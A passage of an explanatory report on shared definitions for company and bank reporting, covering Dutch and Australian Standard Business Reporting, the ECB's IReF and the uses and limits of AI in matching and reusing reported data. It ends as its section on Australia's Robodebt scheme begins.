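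## Shared definitions in Dutch company filings and bank statistics

The mismatch that France found between definitions of income also arises with something as simple as the number of people a company employs.

### One firm and three staff numbers

Suppose a furniture maker has 30 full-time workers all year and hires ten half-time workers on 1 July. A labour inspectorate asks for the number of people on the payroll on 31 December, which is 40. A subsidy office asks for full-time equivalents on that date, which come to 30 + 10 × 0.5 = 35. The statistics office asks for the average number of people over the year, which is also 35, because the firm had 30 people for six months and 40 for the other six.

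The two 35s match by coincidence. The subsidy office's figure is working time on one day, in full-time equivalents, while the statistics office's figure is the average number of people over twelve months. Software that compared the two forms might therefore wrongly indicate that one office could copy its number from the other. If nobody joins or leaves in the next year, the firm will still have 35 full-time equivalents, but its average will rise to 40 people.

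The table shows which of the three numbers an authority can work out from data it already has.

| Data the authority has | People on 31 December | Full-time equivalents on 31 December | Average number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people on 31 December | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with ten marked as half-time | Yes | Yes | No |
| 35 full-time equivalents on 31 December | No | Yes | No |
| Number of people at the end of each month | Yes | No | Yes |
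| Start date, end date and hours of every contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even "average" needs a definition. If the ten had joined on 1 November, the average of the twelve month-ends would be 31.7 and the average of the four quarter-ends 32.5. The midpoint between the opening and closing numbers would still be 35.

Only the contract data can serve all three offices, provided they include an identifier for each employee and the length of a full-time week. The identifier ensures that somebody with two part-time contracts counts as one person. The length of the week matters because an 18-hour contract is half a job if full-time means 36 hours, but 0.45 of a job if it means 40 hours. The firm would have to hand over records on 40 individuals instead of three totals, and report every change of hours.

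Lawmakers could instead make all three offices use the same number, but this can change a company's legal duties. In the Netherlands, the average number of employees is one of three measures that decide a company's size class. KPMG's *Factsheet Dutch Accounting Standards 2025* lists the limits for a small company as fewer than 50 employees, EUR 7.5 million in assets and EUR 15 million in turnover. A toy retailer that averages 45 employees but has 55 in December is below the staff limit. If the law used the December number to spare companies a calculation, the retailer would be above it. If it also exceeded one of the other limits, it could become medium-sized and have to pay for an audit.

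### The Dutch data dictionary

The Netherlands has spent two decades building common definitions for companies' financial reports. Like France's payroll system, its Standard Business Reporting (SBR) system relies on a data dictionary, the Dutch Taxonomy. A good dictionary would list the furniture maker's three staff numbers as separate items so that nobody could confuse them. Software makers build the dictionary into their bookkeeping programs, so a company can produce its tax return and annual accounts from the same records.

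The dictionary and the system for sending reports have been in use since January 2007, according to the Dutch government's *Update over voortgang NTP/XBRL*, a progress report to parliament. From the start, companies could use them to file annual accounts with the Chamber of Commerce, which runs the business register, declare profits to the tax office and send data to the statistics office.

A company using SBR still sends each of these reports separately. A credit report goes to the bank and a tax return to the tax administration, according to SBR Nederland, the programme's official information service. Preparing them takes less time, because the software fills in every report from figures that the company or its accountant has labelled once. This is less than von der Leyen promised with "Only Once", but SBR covers tax returns, which EU Inc. would not change.

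### How a company labels and checks a figure

The labels use XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), an open standard for business data. Suppose the furniture maker is Dutch and paid EUR 1.4 million in wages in 2025. Its books show the sum under an account called "4000 Staff". The accountant links this account to the dictionary's item for wages and salaries, a step known as mapping. The software can then label the amount with the item, company, year and currency, so the tax office's computer can interpret the figure correctly whatever the firm calls the account.

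Software can then automatically detect that a required item is missing, that a field contains text instead of a number, or that the parts do not add up to the total. The company sends the finished report through Digipoort, which SBR Nederland's *SBR International* describes as the government's electronic post office. In a consultation on digital filing, the Dutch government said it expected automated checks to improve the quality of annual accounts, although companies would have to adapt or replace their software.

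These checks find missing items and arithmetic errors, but they can easily miss a wrong label. If the accountant links a temp agency's invoices to wages, the totals still add up, and the wrong amount goes into every report that includes wages. An accountant who filled in each form by hand might have made the mistake on only one.

Mapping also has to continue after the first year, because the dictionary changes when the law does. According to the Dutch government, software that handles XBRL well can load a new version without reprogramming. But the company or its accountant must check whether the changes affect its books and, if necessary, link the accounts again. The government therefore wanted to limit changes to one or two a year.

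### Profit under tax law and company law

*Cross domain standardisation with SBR*, a leaflet by SBR Nederland, claims that tax figures, annual reports and major statistics "are all based on the same definitions". When the project began, this was not true of profit, probably the most important figure in a company's accounts.

Suppose the furniture maker buys a van for EUR 50,000 and expects to use it for four years. In its annual accounts it deducts EUR 12,500 a year. If the tax rules spread the cost over five years, it may deduct only EUR 10,000 in its tax return, so its taxable profit is EUR 2,500 higher than the profit in its accounts. Both figures are correct, so the company still has to calculate two profits even if a dictionary defines each one precisely.

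The Dutch government's solution was a bill, before parliament in 2007, that would let small companies draw up their annual accounts under tax rules, so that one profit figure could serve for both reports. The government expected this to greatly increase use of the dictionary. Several large banks also said they preferred tax-based figures when deciding on loans, so the same data might be useful to them. But tax rules are meant for calculating a tax bill, so accounts based on them may give a supplier or investor a poorer picture of how the company is doing.

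Statisticians can spare companies some surveys by using data that the tax office already has. *Using XBRL in a Statistical Context* notes that Statistics Netherlands was increasingly relying on VAT and profit tax data. However, tax data do not always fit statisticians' needs. For instance, several companies under common ownership may file one VAT return together. If one makes furniture and another runs hotels, statisticians have to estimate how to divide the turnover between the two industries.

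### Use and savings in the Netherlands

Companies were slow to use SBR while it was voluntary. By 2007, software makers had added the dictionary to programs that covered about 90% of Dutch businesses, by the project's own estimate, but few reports for 2006 arrived in XBRL. The government explained that this kind of saving, unlike the saving from abolishing a report, reaches companies only when they or their accountants start using the new function.

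In May 2011, ministers agreed with industry and public bodies to make SBR the only standard for financial reports to the tax office, the statistics office and the chambers of commerce from January 2013 (XBRL Nederland, *XBRL/SBR per 1 januari 2013 de enige standaard voor financieel rapporteren*, 2011). The tax administration's first mandate, in 2014 according to XBRL US's *SBR Case Study* (2023), substantially increased use. A case study by XBRL (2019) reported that 85% of corporate income tax filings were in XBRL.

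SBR handled nearly 60 million messages in 2025, up from 42 million in 2018 (XBRL International, *Dutch SBR approaches 60 million XBRL submissions*, 2026). Most of these must be tax filings, since the business register expects only about 865,000 annual reports a year from micro, small and medium-sized companies (SBR Nederland, 2025). Schools and housing associations also file their annual reports through SBR. The growth is good evidence that the system works at scale, but not that companies report less. A strict once-only rule should reduce the number of messages.

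The savings are much harder to establish. The Dutch government wanted to cut the administrative burden by 25% by the end of 2007, the same percentage the Commission is targeting today. According to an OECD report quoted by XBRL US, success depended heavily on three large measures. The biggest, XBRL and shared reporting across government, was supposed to save about EUR 750 million.

By March 2007, the finance ministry had counted EUR 3.23 billion in net savings, or about 20% of the original burden of EUR 16.4 billion. These figures come from the Dutch national audit office's follow-up report, *Reductie administratieve lasten voor het bedrijfsleven* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2008). The government was about EUR 870 million short of its target. The XBRL project could have closed most of that gap, but it cannot have saved much by then because so few companies were using it.

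The audit office also examined 20 of 194 measures and found that the government's reported savings of EUR 657 million from them were about EUR 68 million too high. Companies noticed less relief than the government reported, partly because officials had assumed that every firm obeyed the old rules. Some firms also kept doing paperwork that the law no longer required, because they needed it themselves. These findings concern the whole programme, but the last one applies to SBR too. A company has to keep books to run its business, so labelling its figures saves only the work of turning the books into reports.

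Several years later, officials were still trying to extend the use of the simplified profit tax return through XBRL, according to the Dutch government's *Programma Regeldruk Bedrijven*. No audited figure appears to exist for what SBR has saved Dutch companies since it became compulsory.

### Australia's version

Australia started a similar project soon after the Netherlands, drawing on the Dutch dictionary and transfer system. The Australian project's results are better documented. In 2007 the Australian Treasury predicted that SBR would save businesses A$795 million a year from 2013–14. It assumed that 60% of businesses would be using the system by then, and that a small business would cut its reporting time from 38 hours a year to 26.

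Australian officials did thorough work on definitions, removing duplicates to cut the 26,537 data items in about 417 financial reports by 78%, to 5,923. The system opened in July 2010. More than a year later, about 80,000 businesses had software that included the dictionary of definitions, but only about 1,000 were using it to file reports.

*Impacts of COAG Reforms*, a review by the Australian government's independent economic advisory body, the Productivity Commission, estimated that the system's benefits had reached about A$3 million a year by early 2012. The government had spent A$169 million on the system by 2010. The Commission attributed the low use partly to SBR being voluntary and covering too few of the common forms. Many businesses also found the existing online forms quick and reliable, so SBR offered them little.

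Despite the shared definitions, the Australian Bureau of Statistics was unwilling to share a filing channel and withdrew from SBR early on. Its law did not allow it to contract out data collection to another organisation, and it did not want to be responsible for the secrecy of data passing through a system it did not control. It still told the review that SBR was "a great idea". Its withdrawal was costly because the Treasury had forecast considerable value from its participation.

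*Standard Business Reporting* (Evans, Tran-Nam and Zakowska, 2012), a study for an accountants' association, found that about half of the SBR users surveyed had noticed no reduction in reporting costs. Only 10% had noticed a reduction, of about 15%. The survey probably included few users, since few businesses were filing this way. Most of those who had saved nothing expected to do so once SBR covered more forms, and the researchers recommended making SBR compulsory in the longer term.

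The results improved after 2014. iTnews' *Tax office claims $1 billion in savings from SBR* reports that the tax office said SBR had saved business and government A$400 million in 2014–15, based on data audited by the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics. XBRL International's *UPDATE* reports that the tax office later put the saving at A$1.2 billion a year in its annual report, 50% more than originally forecast.

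From July 2014, medium and large employers had to use SBR-compatible standards for data on pension contributions, and the tax office said the pension industry offered the greatest savings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dealings between employers and pension funds, while the forecast was about reports to government, so the benefit does not show that the forecast was merely a few years early. The A$400 million is about A$27 for each of the year's 15 million transactions, which is plausible if SBR replaced manual processing. The Australian case suggests that common definitions can save a great deal, but mostly after the law requires people to use them.

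### One statistical report for euro area banks

Banks have more to gain from shared definitions than most companies, because they report far more data. The European Central Bank (ECB) needs statistics on lending, deposits and interest rates to set monetary policy. Banks send these to their national central bank, which has its own forms and additional questions. A banking group with subsidiaries in five euro area countries may have to prepare similar statistics in five ways.

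The ECB's Integrated Reporting Framework (IReF) would replace these national collections with one set of requirements that applies directly to every bank in the euro area. It would combine statistics on banks' balance sheets, interest rates and securities with AnaCredit, a database of individual loans to companies.

Suppose a bank in Vienna lends EUR 200,000 to a bakery. The loan counts toward the bank's total business lending and its average interest rate for new loans, and it has its own record in AnaCredit. Under IReF, the bank could report the loan's amount, interest rate, dates and borrower once, and the central bank would calculate the totals. KPMG's *IReF update on the reporting regulations for banks* describes this as a more granular approach to reporting. This is the same solution as collecting the furniture maker's contracts instead of its three staff numbers. Details of a business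 loan are also easier to share than an employee's working hours because they contain less personal data.

Some country-specific requirements would remain. The ECB (2026) says it will make them consistent with IReF, which should make them easier to meet.

### Statistical, supervisory and resolution data

IReF covers only statistics. Banks also report their capital and risks to supervisors, and send resolution authorities data for planning how to wind up a bank if it fails. The Joint Bank Reporting Committee coordinates efforts to combine all three kinds of reporting. Preparatory work on a common data dictionary began in late 2025, with banking industry representatives taking part. The committee has not yet settled its long-term strategy.

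The same loan can have different values in these reports. Suppose the Viennese bank expects to lose EUR 20,000 of the EUR 200,000 it lent to the bakery. An authority compiling statistics on credit in the economy needs the EUR 200,000 that the bakery owes, while a supervisor valuing the bank's assets needs the EUR 180,000 that remains after the expected loss. Neither figure alone would suit both authorities, but they can agree to collect the debt and the expected loss, and calculate the loan's value from those.

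Statisticians and supervisors also look at different organisations. If a bank has a branch in Milan, the branch's loans belong in Italian banking statistics, which show how much credit is available in Italy. The supervisor wants to see the risks across the whole banking group, wherever it made the loans. To use the same data for both purposes, authorities need to know which office made each loan and which group that office belongs to. They also have to exclude loans between the group's own companies from the group's total.

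The definitions are in separate laws, and no single institution can change all of them. The ECB adopts its own regulations on banking statistics. Parliament and the Council adopt the banking law that governs supervisory reporting, while the European Banking Authority drafts the detailed standards and the Commission approves them. Resolution reporting has its own legislation. The ECB can therefore create a single statistical report for banks largely on its own authority, but merging it with supervisory and resolution reporting requires all these institutions to agree.

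### The IReF timetable

On 8 June 2026, the ECB announced the main dates for IReF, which depend on the adoption of the regulation.

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Public consultation on the draft regulation | Second half of 2027 |
| One-year pilot | From the second quarter of 2030 |
| First official reports | Second quarter of 2031 |
| Old and new reports in parallel | For the first year of official reporting |

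The ECB had earlier planned for reporting to start in the fourth quarter of 2029, according to MLex's *EU banks' reporting under new framework to start in 2029, ECB says*, but the start is now about 18 months later. The implementation plan had already been delayed by half a year before the June announcement. banking.vision's *IReF implementation plan postponed to mid 2026* warned that banks might have too little time, only about two years, between seeing the draft rules and starting the pilot.

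Banks have reason to prefer the later date. KPMG estimates that the new timetable gives them about two and a half years to prepare, which it calls the first realistic period. KPMG and banking.vision both write for banks that may need help with the change, so they have an interest in stressing the work involved. The EBF (2026), the European banks' association, welcomed the dates because they give its members a clear basis for planning.

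The ECB expects IReF to reduce the reporting burden, but its announcement gives no estimate of the savings or the costs. The costs will come before the savings, because banks must adapt and test their systems and then send both the old and the new reports for a year. They will see little relief before the second quarter of 2032, well after the Commission's 2029 deadline for cutting the administrative burden.

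### Whether to agree on definitions first

Six governments that opposed the EU entry point for cyber incidents made common definitions a precondition, and there is a good case for agreeing on definitions first. If an office receives a figure of 35 full-time equivalents and treats it as an average of 35 people, a faster connection will not correct the error. The company may not notice, because it did not send the figure to that office itself. Agreeing on definitions can also save work before anybody connects a database. Australian officials found that most of the data items in their reports were duplicates, and software makers no longer had to build the ones they removed into their programs.

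The main argument against harmonising definitions is that it takes years and the benefits come late. Australia spent A$169 million on a system that hardly anybody used at first, and euro area banks will wait until the 2030s for theirs. Meanwhile, companies keep retyping names and addresses that need little or no harmonisation. Governments could share those details now, as EU Inc. would require, and deal with the harder items later. The savings would be smaller, but companies would get them much sooner. AI data-matching tools may also speed up the search for corresponding items, though they cannot determine which definition the law should use.

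Shared definitions can also make laws harder to change. If five laws use the same definition of an employee and the labour ministry wants to include people who work through delivery apps, it has to persuade four other ministries or add a new item to the dictionary, which companies then have to map. Some of this rigidity is useful, because companies lose time when ministries keep changing their forms. But if the dictionary changes only once or twice a year, a government that needs to pay out emergency aid within weeks may have to delay it or use a separate form.

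Authorities can reduce this problem by agreeing on definitions of basic facts, such as the start date and weekly hours of a contract, and letting lawmakers combine them as each law requires. If a new law counted only employees who work at least ten hours a week, the furniture maker would not have to report anything new. This seems the most promising approach for data that change often and serve many purposes, such as payroll. It requires extra data, and its other main limit is that authorities cannot calculate a figure if nobody collected the facts it depends on.

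The EU is unlikely to meet the Commission's 2029 target unless it builds on existing dictionaries. In the Netherlands, the date set for compulsory use came six years after the dictionary was working, even though the country had to persuade the ministries of only one government.

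## What AI can do with data that companies have reported

Von der Leyen did not say what the AI in "Only Once" would do. It would probably include language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Authorities could use them to find overlapping obligations in laws, match fields across different forms, extract figures from documents, flag entries that look wrong, and answer another authority's questions from data already on file. Comparing laws or forms requires only public texts and blank forms, but the other tasks require giving the model companies' actual reports.

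### Finding overlapping obligations in laws

To merge two reporting obligations, someone must first know that both exist. The EU has about 180,000 legal acts, and the reporting obligations in them often look much like the provisions around them. For example, "Member States shall notify the Commission of those rules" is a reporting obligation, but a sentence listing what an annual report "shall include" is not, because it only sets the content of a report that another sentence requires.

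In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) measured how well software can tell such sentences apart. They collected 5,253 sentences from 136 EU acts, used most of them to train language models, and then tested several methods on 788 sentences that the models had not seen.

| Method | Obligations found, out of 263 | False alarms among 525 other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 60 | 6 |
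| Small language model, given five examples | 246 | 137 |
| Small language model, trained on thousands of examples | 241 | 37 |

Keyword rules missed more than three quarters of the obligations. The model given five examples found nearly all of them, but over a third of what it flagged was wrong. Training removed most of these false alarms but made the model miss five more obligations. The models improved only slowly after about 3,000 examples, so a ministry could probably build a similar tool for its own laws by labelling a manageable number of examples.

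The test was easier than real work in one way, because a third of the sentences were obligations. If only 50 of 1,000 sentences were obligations, the trained model would find 46 of them and raise about 67 false alarms at the same error rates. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, since the researchers deliberately included difficult sentences in the test, but a lawyer would still have to check every sentence the model flagged.

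People disagree about these sentences as well. They come from a collection in which legal experts marked the obligations for the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. The Centre (2024) warns that the marks may be inconsistent because only one expert read each document. Koniaris and colleagues wrote five criteria and had reviewers apply them independently. The reviewers' agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When trained people disagree, it is unclear what a perfect score for a model would mean.

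In an earlier test on 991 paragraphs of EU law, language models given only instructions and a few examples were much worse at finding reporting obligations than a smaller model trained on the task (Corazza, Palmirani and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Requests Modelling in European Legislation with a Hybrid AI Approach*). The best of them scored 0.52 and the trained model 0.72, out of a maximum of 1, on a measure that penalises both missed obligations and false alarms. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are far more capable, so 0.52 is probably out of date. But the test mostly covers duties of EU institutions, such as a Commission report to Parliament, and abolishing those would save companies nothing.

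### The employers' burden index

*A Business-Centric Approach to Cutting Red Tape* (2025) describes a more ambitious prototype, an AI tool to measure how much paperwork each law causes. The Employers' Group of the European Economic and Social Committee (an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups) commissioned the study from the consultancies Sira Consulting and Y.digital, which built the tool.

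The tool splits a law into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these numbers with those of known examples and marks the passages whose numbers are similar. A language model then turns the marked passages into a table of obligations, including the frequency of each and the businesses it affects. Ordinary software counts the obligations and weights them by type, so that a permit counts for more than a notification.

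The consultants ran the tool on more than 1,800 regulations and directives. In a sample of ten, a regulation on fluorinated gases ranked first with 15 obligations, while one on plant pests ranked last with 17 because its types of obligation had lower weights. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, which the consultants chose using a simple scale for illustration. It also leaves out benefits, so a report counts the same whether inspectors rely on it or nobody reads it.

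Detecting overlaps would be the most useful function for "Only Once". The study describes this as a further step, in which the model would compare the summaries of several laws. It gives sample results from the tool but no measured error rate, and reports that the model sometimes put obligations in the wrong category or invented new categories.

In one sample result, the tool marked a company's duty to publish an annual statement on its website as a reporting obligation. Koniaris and colleagues would exclude it, because the company sends nothing to an authority. Because their definitions differ, the two tools would count different numbers of obligations in the same law even if neither made a mistake.

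A list of obligations is also only a first step. Two laws may both require an annual emissions report, but one may require emissions per factory and the other for the whole group. Somebody has to compare the individual data fields, which are often in national forms or detailed implementing rules rather than in the law itself.

### The Commission's own tools

The Commission has worked on mapping reporting obligations since at least 2023. In November of that year, *Legal data space* (Kormann, 2023) described how the EU's Publications Office was analysing its legal database to find out who reports to whom, by when and how often.

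In February 2026 the Commission released eReporting, a free AI tool for public administrations, small and medium-sized firms, universities and some others. Users upload legal acts and other documents, and the tool maps the reporting obligations and helps to write activity reports, according to the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation's *eReporting, the Commission's new AI-based tool is out!* (2026). The Commission's translation department developed it (The Brussels Times, *EU launches free AI tool to streamline reporting across 30 languages*). The tool may help a small firm find out which reports it must submit and write them faster, but the firm still has to send every report. If AI makes reports easy enough to write, ministries may feel less pressure to abolish duplicates.

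The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), from April, announced another tool, which would help officials manage EU laws and identify overlaps and gaps. The document also promises to apply the once-only principle when the Commission designs reporting requirements. Von der Leyen combined these two ideas in her Taormina proposal less than six months later. The April document treats them separately, and both concern how the Commission writes and manages laws, not what authorities do with companies' data. According to Bertuzzi's *EU plans to use AI to improve laws, how they are embedded* (2026), a draft from March had said that AI should support human oversight without replacing it.

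Recording a reporting obligation when officials write it would be easier than searching for it years later. Palmirani, Corazza and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for this with Commission funding, described in *Hybrid AI to Enhance Legal Drafting with LEOS*. LEOS is the Commission's open-source software for drafting laws. In the prototype, the official picks a template with blanks for the action, the topic and the deadline, and AI adds labels that other software can use to identify who must report what to whom, and when.

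Software could use such labels to list all the reports that go to the same authority, without interpreting any legal text. The prototype's templates cover only the Commission's reports to Parliament and the Council. Officials would also have to label each figure in company reports, because two reports with the same deadline and topic may still require different data.

### Data matching between forms

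Data matching means finding which items in different forms or databases correspond to each other. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of research on preparing data with language models, gives the example of matching "employee ID" with "staff number". Software that compares spelling would miss this match, but a language model can find it because it has learned from many texts that the two phrases mean much the same.

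The first obstacle is the number of possible matches. When Australian officials built their reporting dictionary, they had 26,537 data items, which make about 352 million possible pairs. *Schemora* (2025) describes a method that avoids comparing most pairs. A search program first picks a few fields with similar meanings, and a language model then ranks only those. With ten candidates per item, the Australians would have needed about 265,000 comparisons. The method works with ordinary language models and requires no training examples.

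A data field's name can mislead when read on its own. *ConStruM* (2026) gives the example of CHARTTIME, a field in a hospital database that could mean the time when a nurse observed something or the time when she typed it in. A neighbouring field, STORETIME, contains the time of entry, so CHARTTIME must be the time of observation. A model given only one field at a time lacks this clue. The same problem could occur on a tax form where "date" might mean the date of an invoice or of its payment.

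*Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models did better than an older matching program in tests on hospital data because they could use the written descriptions of the fields. The method combines several answers by majority vote and still relies on people to check the proposed matches. The paper also warns that the most advanced models usually run on their providers' computers, which raises privacy concerns. The privacy risk is lower if an authority sends only field names and descriptions, although sample entries can make a match easier to find.

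Hospital databases are a reasonable test of the method because they contain many technical fields with similar names. They are weaker evidence that it would work on tax or statistics forms, where a few words in a law may decide whether two fields match. A tool for authorities should therefore also give the model each field's legal definition, and distinguish between items that are identical, items that software can convert, and items that are only related.

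The same technique could help companies. In the Netherlands, an accountant links each account in a company's books to an item in the national data dictionary. A language model could propose these links and explain each one, and the accountant would only have to approve or correct them.

### Reading figures out of documents

Authorities also hold information in letters, scans and PDFs that software cannot easily use. When a Lithuanian company extract arrives in Zagreb as a PDF, an official may have to translate it and retype the address. A language model could do both. The official's software would send the model the document and a list of required fields, and the model would return a value for each. The official would then check the values against the original and approve them.

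A model can misread a digit, take a figure from the wrong column or fill in a value that the document does not contain. Checking that totals add up usually catches a misread digit, but it misses figures copied from last year's column, because those add up too. The consultants behind the employers' burden index tried to prevent invented values by telling their model to extract only what a text states explicitly. Where the model found no frequency for an obligation, the table shows "N/A".

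Language models are particularly weak at interpreting images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. This is a good reason to prefer text files to scans, although counting mugs is different from reading a balance sheet.

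A file in which each figure already has a label is better than a document that AI has to read. If a company's software produces a PDF from its accounts and the authority's AI then turns the PDF back into figures, the extra steps only add a chance of error. Using AI to read documents makes most sense for old records, foreign certificates and filings from the smallest firms.

### Flagging implausible entries

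Suppose the Dutch furniture maker from the previous section paid EUR 1.4 million in wages but accidentally reported EUR 14 million. Ordinary software can catch this by comparing the figure with last year's or with the wages of similar firms. A language model is useful when a strange figure might have a good explanation. If wages doubled because the firm took over a competitor, the model could find the takeover in the notes to its accounts, so the authority would not need to ask the firm.

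These checks fit von der Leyen's phrase "efficient use", but companies still have to file, and the checks can create extra work. If authorities received a million returns with 200 items each and wrongly flagged 1% of the items, companies would get two million unnecessary questions. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce the questions but let more errors through.

An authority should also be careful about letting AI correct the data it flags. A wrong correction may change a company's tax bill without anyone noticing, while a wrong flag leads to a phone call or an email. Once the data is shared, the wrong correction could also appear in several offices.

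### Answering a request from data already held

Answering an authority's question without contacting the company is the task closest to what von der Leyen promised. Suppose a labour inspectorate wants to know which furniture makers in Utrecht employed more than 50 people in March. An official types the question, a language model translates it into a database query, and the database returns the list. The figures come from the records, not the model, which reduces the risk of invented answers.

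The model could still choose the wrong table or month, and the result would look as convincing as a correct one. It might also treat a missing record as zero employees. The official therefore needs to see which data the query used and how old they are. The database should control what each office may see, because instructing a language model to withhold data is a much weaker safeguard than blocking access to the data.

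Many requests recur every year. Once somebody has checked the query for such a request, the authority can save the query and rerun it without AI. The authority would then need the model only for new questions.

### Approving matches once or interpreting every return

Almost all these tasks can be done in two ways, and the choice between them probably matters more than the choice of model. AI can propose a match between two fields, and once people approve it, ordinary software saves it as a rule and applies it to every return. Alternatively, AI can decide afresh what every entry means in each return.

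Interpreting every return requires extremely high accuracy, because a return contains many items. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one item does not make another more likely, the calculation is simple:

share of returns without an error = (accuracy per item)^(number of items)

The table applies it to a return with 200 items.

| Accuracy per item | Average errors per return | Returns without any error |
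|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99% |

A model that is 99% accurate on each item would leave at least one error in almost seven out of eight returns. For 99% of returns to be free of errors, it could make only one mistake in about 20,000 items.

In practice errors are rarely independent, so the share of error-free returns can be higher or lower than independence would imply. If the model always misreads the same two of the 200 fields, its accuracy is still 99%, but every return contains errors. If instead it fails completely on the 1% of returns that are bad scans and reads the rest perfectly, 99% of returns are error-free. An authority therefore needs to know how errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

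Checking is manageable if officials approve each match only once. At five minutes per match, one official could check all 200 fields in about 17 hours. If AI instead interpreted a million 200-field returns and officials had to check just 1% of the items, that would be two million checks. At a minute each, they would take more than 33,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 20 people.

The drawback is that a wrong match affects every company, as a faulty income calculation affected a great many people in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Officials who see 195 correct proposals in a row may also stop reading carefully. But a fixed rule is easier to repair. When one company complains about the field, the authority can correct the rule and recalculate every company's figures. If AI makes a different mistake in each return, each company has to find its own error.

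A fixed rule also gives the same result next year, even if the AI provider has replaced the model, and an official can show the rule to a company that disputes a figure. The rule must be updated when forms change, as France's payroll standard does every year, but only the changed fields would need new matches.

Fixed rules can't process some material, such as hospitals' descriptions of cyberattacks, because each is worded differently. AI has to interpret each report, and the authority can limit the damage from errors by showing the hospital the AI's interpretation before using it.

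### Consistency across repeated tries

An authority that lets AI interpret every return also needs the model to treat the same entry the same way each time. Most published scores count how often a model is right on a single try, so they are a poor guide to consistency. Kelly and colleagues tested consistency directly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

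The researchers built the test questions only from ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test concentrates on weak points and doesn't give an error rate for forms. But it shows that a small error rate on single tries can hide a larger problem with consistency. That matters because two companies with the same circumstances would expect the same treatment.

The best current models can be very consistent on some data tasks. *CausalDS* (2026) had three models attempt 45 data analysis tasks ten times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded or failed on almost the same tasks every time. The results of GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B varied so much that a single run made them look more reliable than they were. When estimating a number, all three models occasionally gave answers far worse than usual.

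An authority could catch such outliers by running the model twice and sending any differences to an official. If the model is 99% accurate and its errors are independent, the two runs would disagree on about four of the 200 items in a return. Both would be wrong on the same item only about once in 50 returns. Almost no errors would go undetected, but officials would have to check about four million items for every million returns.

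Running the model again does not help if it repeats its mistake, for instance because it misinterprets a legal term. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI on patient records, therefore reports separately how often a model is right on every attempt and how often it gives the same answer each time, right or wrong. Authorities should measure both, and to do so they need returns that experts have already checked.

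### Whether AI makes shared definitions unnecessary

The most ambitious argument for using AI in "Only Once" is that it could spare governments from having to agree on definitions. Each ministry would keep its own form, and AI would translate between them. This would be attractive because agreement is slow. France spent years reducing the number of its definitions of working time, and euro area banks are waiting until the 2030s for a common statistical report.

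Whether it works depends on what companies have already reported.

| An authority has | Another authority needs | Can software work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for each month | Wages for the year | Yes, by adding them up |
| A van's price and purchase date | The yearly deduction under tax rules | Yes, once it contains the tax rule |
| One VAT return for two firms | The turnover of each firm | Only as an estimate |
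| A company's total waste | The waste at each of its sites | No, unless it has only one site |

AI can help with the first two rows by comparing the definitions and drafting the conversion rule. It cannot supply a fact that nobody reported. For example, no program can work out a firm's average staff over the year from its headcount on 31 December alone, though a language model may still produce a plausible number if asked. Statisticians can use estimates if they know roughly how large the errors are, but a company would rightly object if an estimate pushed it over the threshold for a compulsory audit.

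Translation also becomes harder to manage as the number of forms grows. If ten authorities define an item differently and all want to exchange it, they need 90 one-way conversions. With a shared dictionary, each authority converts only to and from the common definition, so they need only 20. When one authority changes its definition, officials have to review 18 conversions without the dictionary and two with it. AI could draft the extra conversions with little effort, but people would still have to approve them.

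If two laws use the word "employee" but only one of them includes company directors, a model can find the difference and quote both laws. A ministry or a court still has to decide whether the two headcounts are interchangeable, because the model's interpretation is not legally binding, however accurate it is.

The argument is partly right where authorities collect basic facts, such as the dates and hours of each contract, because AI makes it easier to keep several definitions and calculate each figure as required.

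### Whether ordinary databases are enough

Sceptics can argue that single reporting needs no AI, and the working systems mostly support them. France distributes payroll data using fixed lists, the Dutch reporting system relies on a shared dictionary and automatic checks, and EU Inc. would use AI only for translations. Passing regular, clearly defined reports through a language model would add cost and uncertainty without an obvious benefit.

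Ordinary databases work only after somebody has found the overlaps and matched the fields. Conventional software is poor at this, as the keyword rules in the test by Koniaris and colleagues showed. AI could give officials a first list of duplicates across thousands of laws, in all the EU's languages, far faster than they could read them. It would shorten the search much more than the negotiations that follow, in which each office has to justify the data it wants to keep.

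Databases also cannot do much with information that arrives as text, such as a foreign certificate, a description of a cyberattack or an explanation of an unusual figure. Today an official usually reads the text and types the result into another system. AI is better compared with this manual work than with a perfect database. A model that makes a few errors may still be an improvement if the official makes some too, provided that the authority measures both error rates and the company can see and correct the result.

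## Errors and legal limits when authorities reuse data

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used tax office data to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis. The scheme, known as Robodebt, concerned welfare benefits, but the income figures came from employers, who had reported their staff's yearly pay to the tax office (King, 2023, *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*). The welfare agency reused those figures without asking the employers again, as authorities would do under "Only Once".

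### How Robodebt created false debts

The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only a yearly figure. The welfare agency, then called the Department of Human Services, divided that figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income people had declared.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and has no work in the other 13. She claims benefit only while out of work, and correctly declares no earnings. Spreading her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each one, including those when she had no job.

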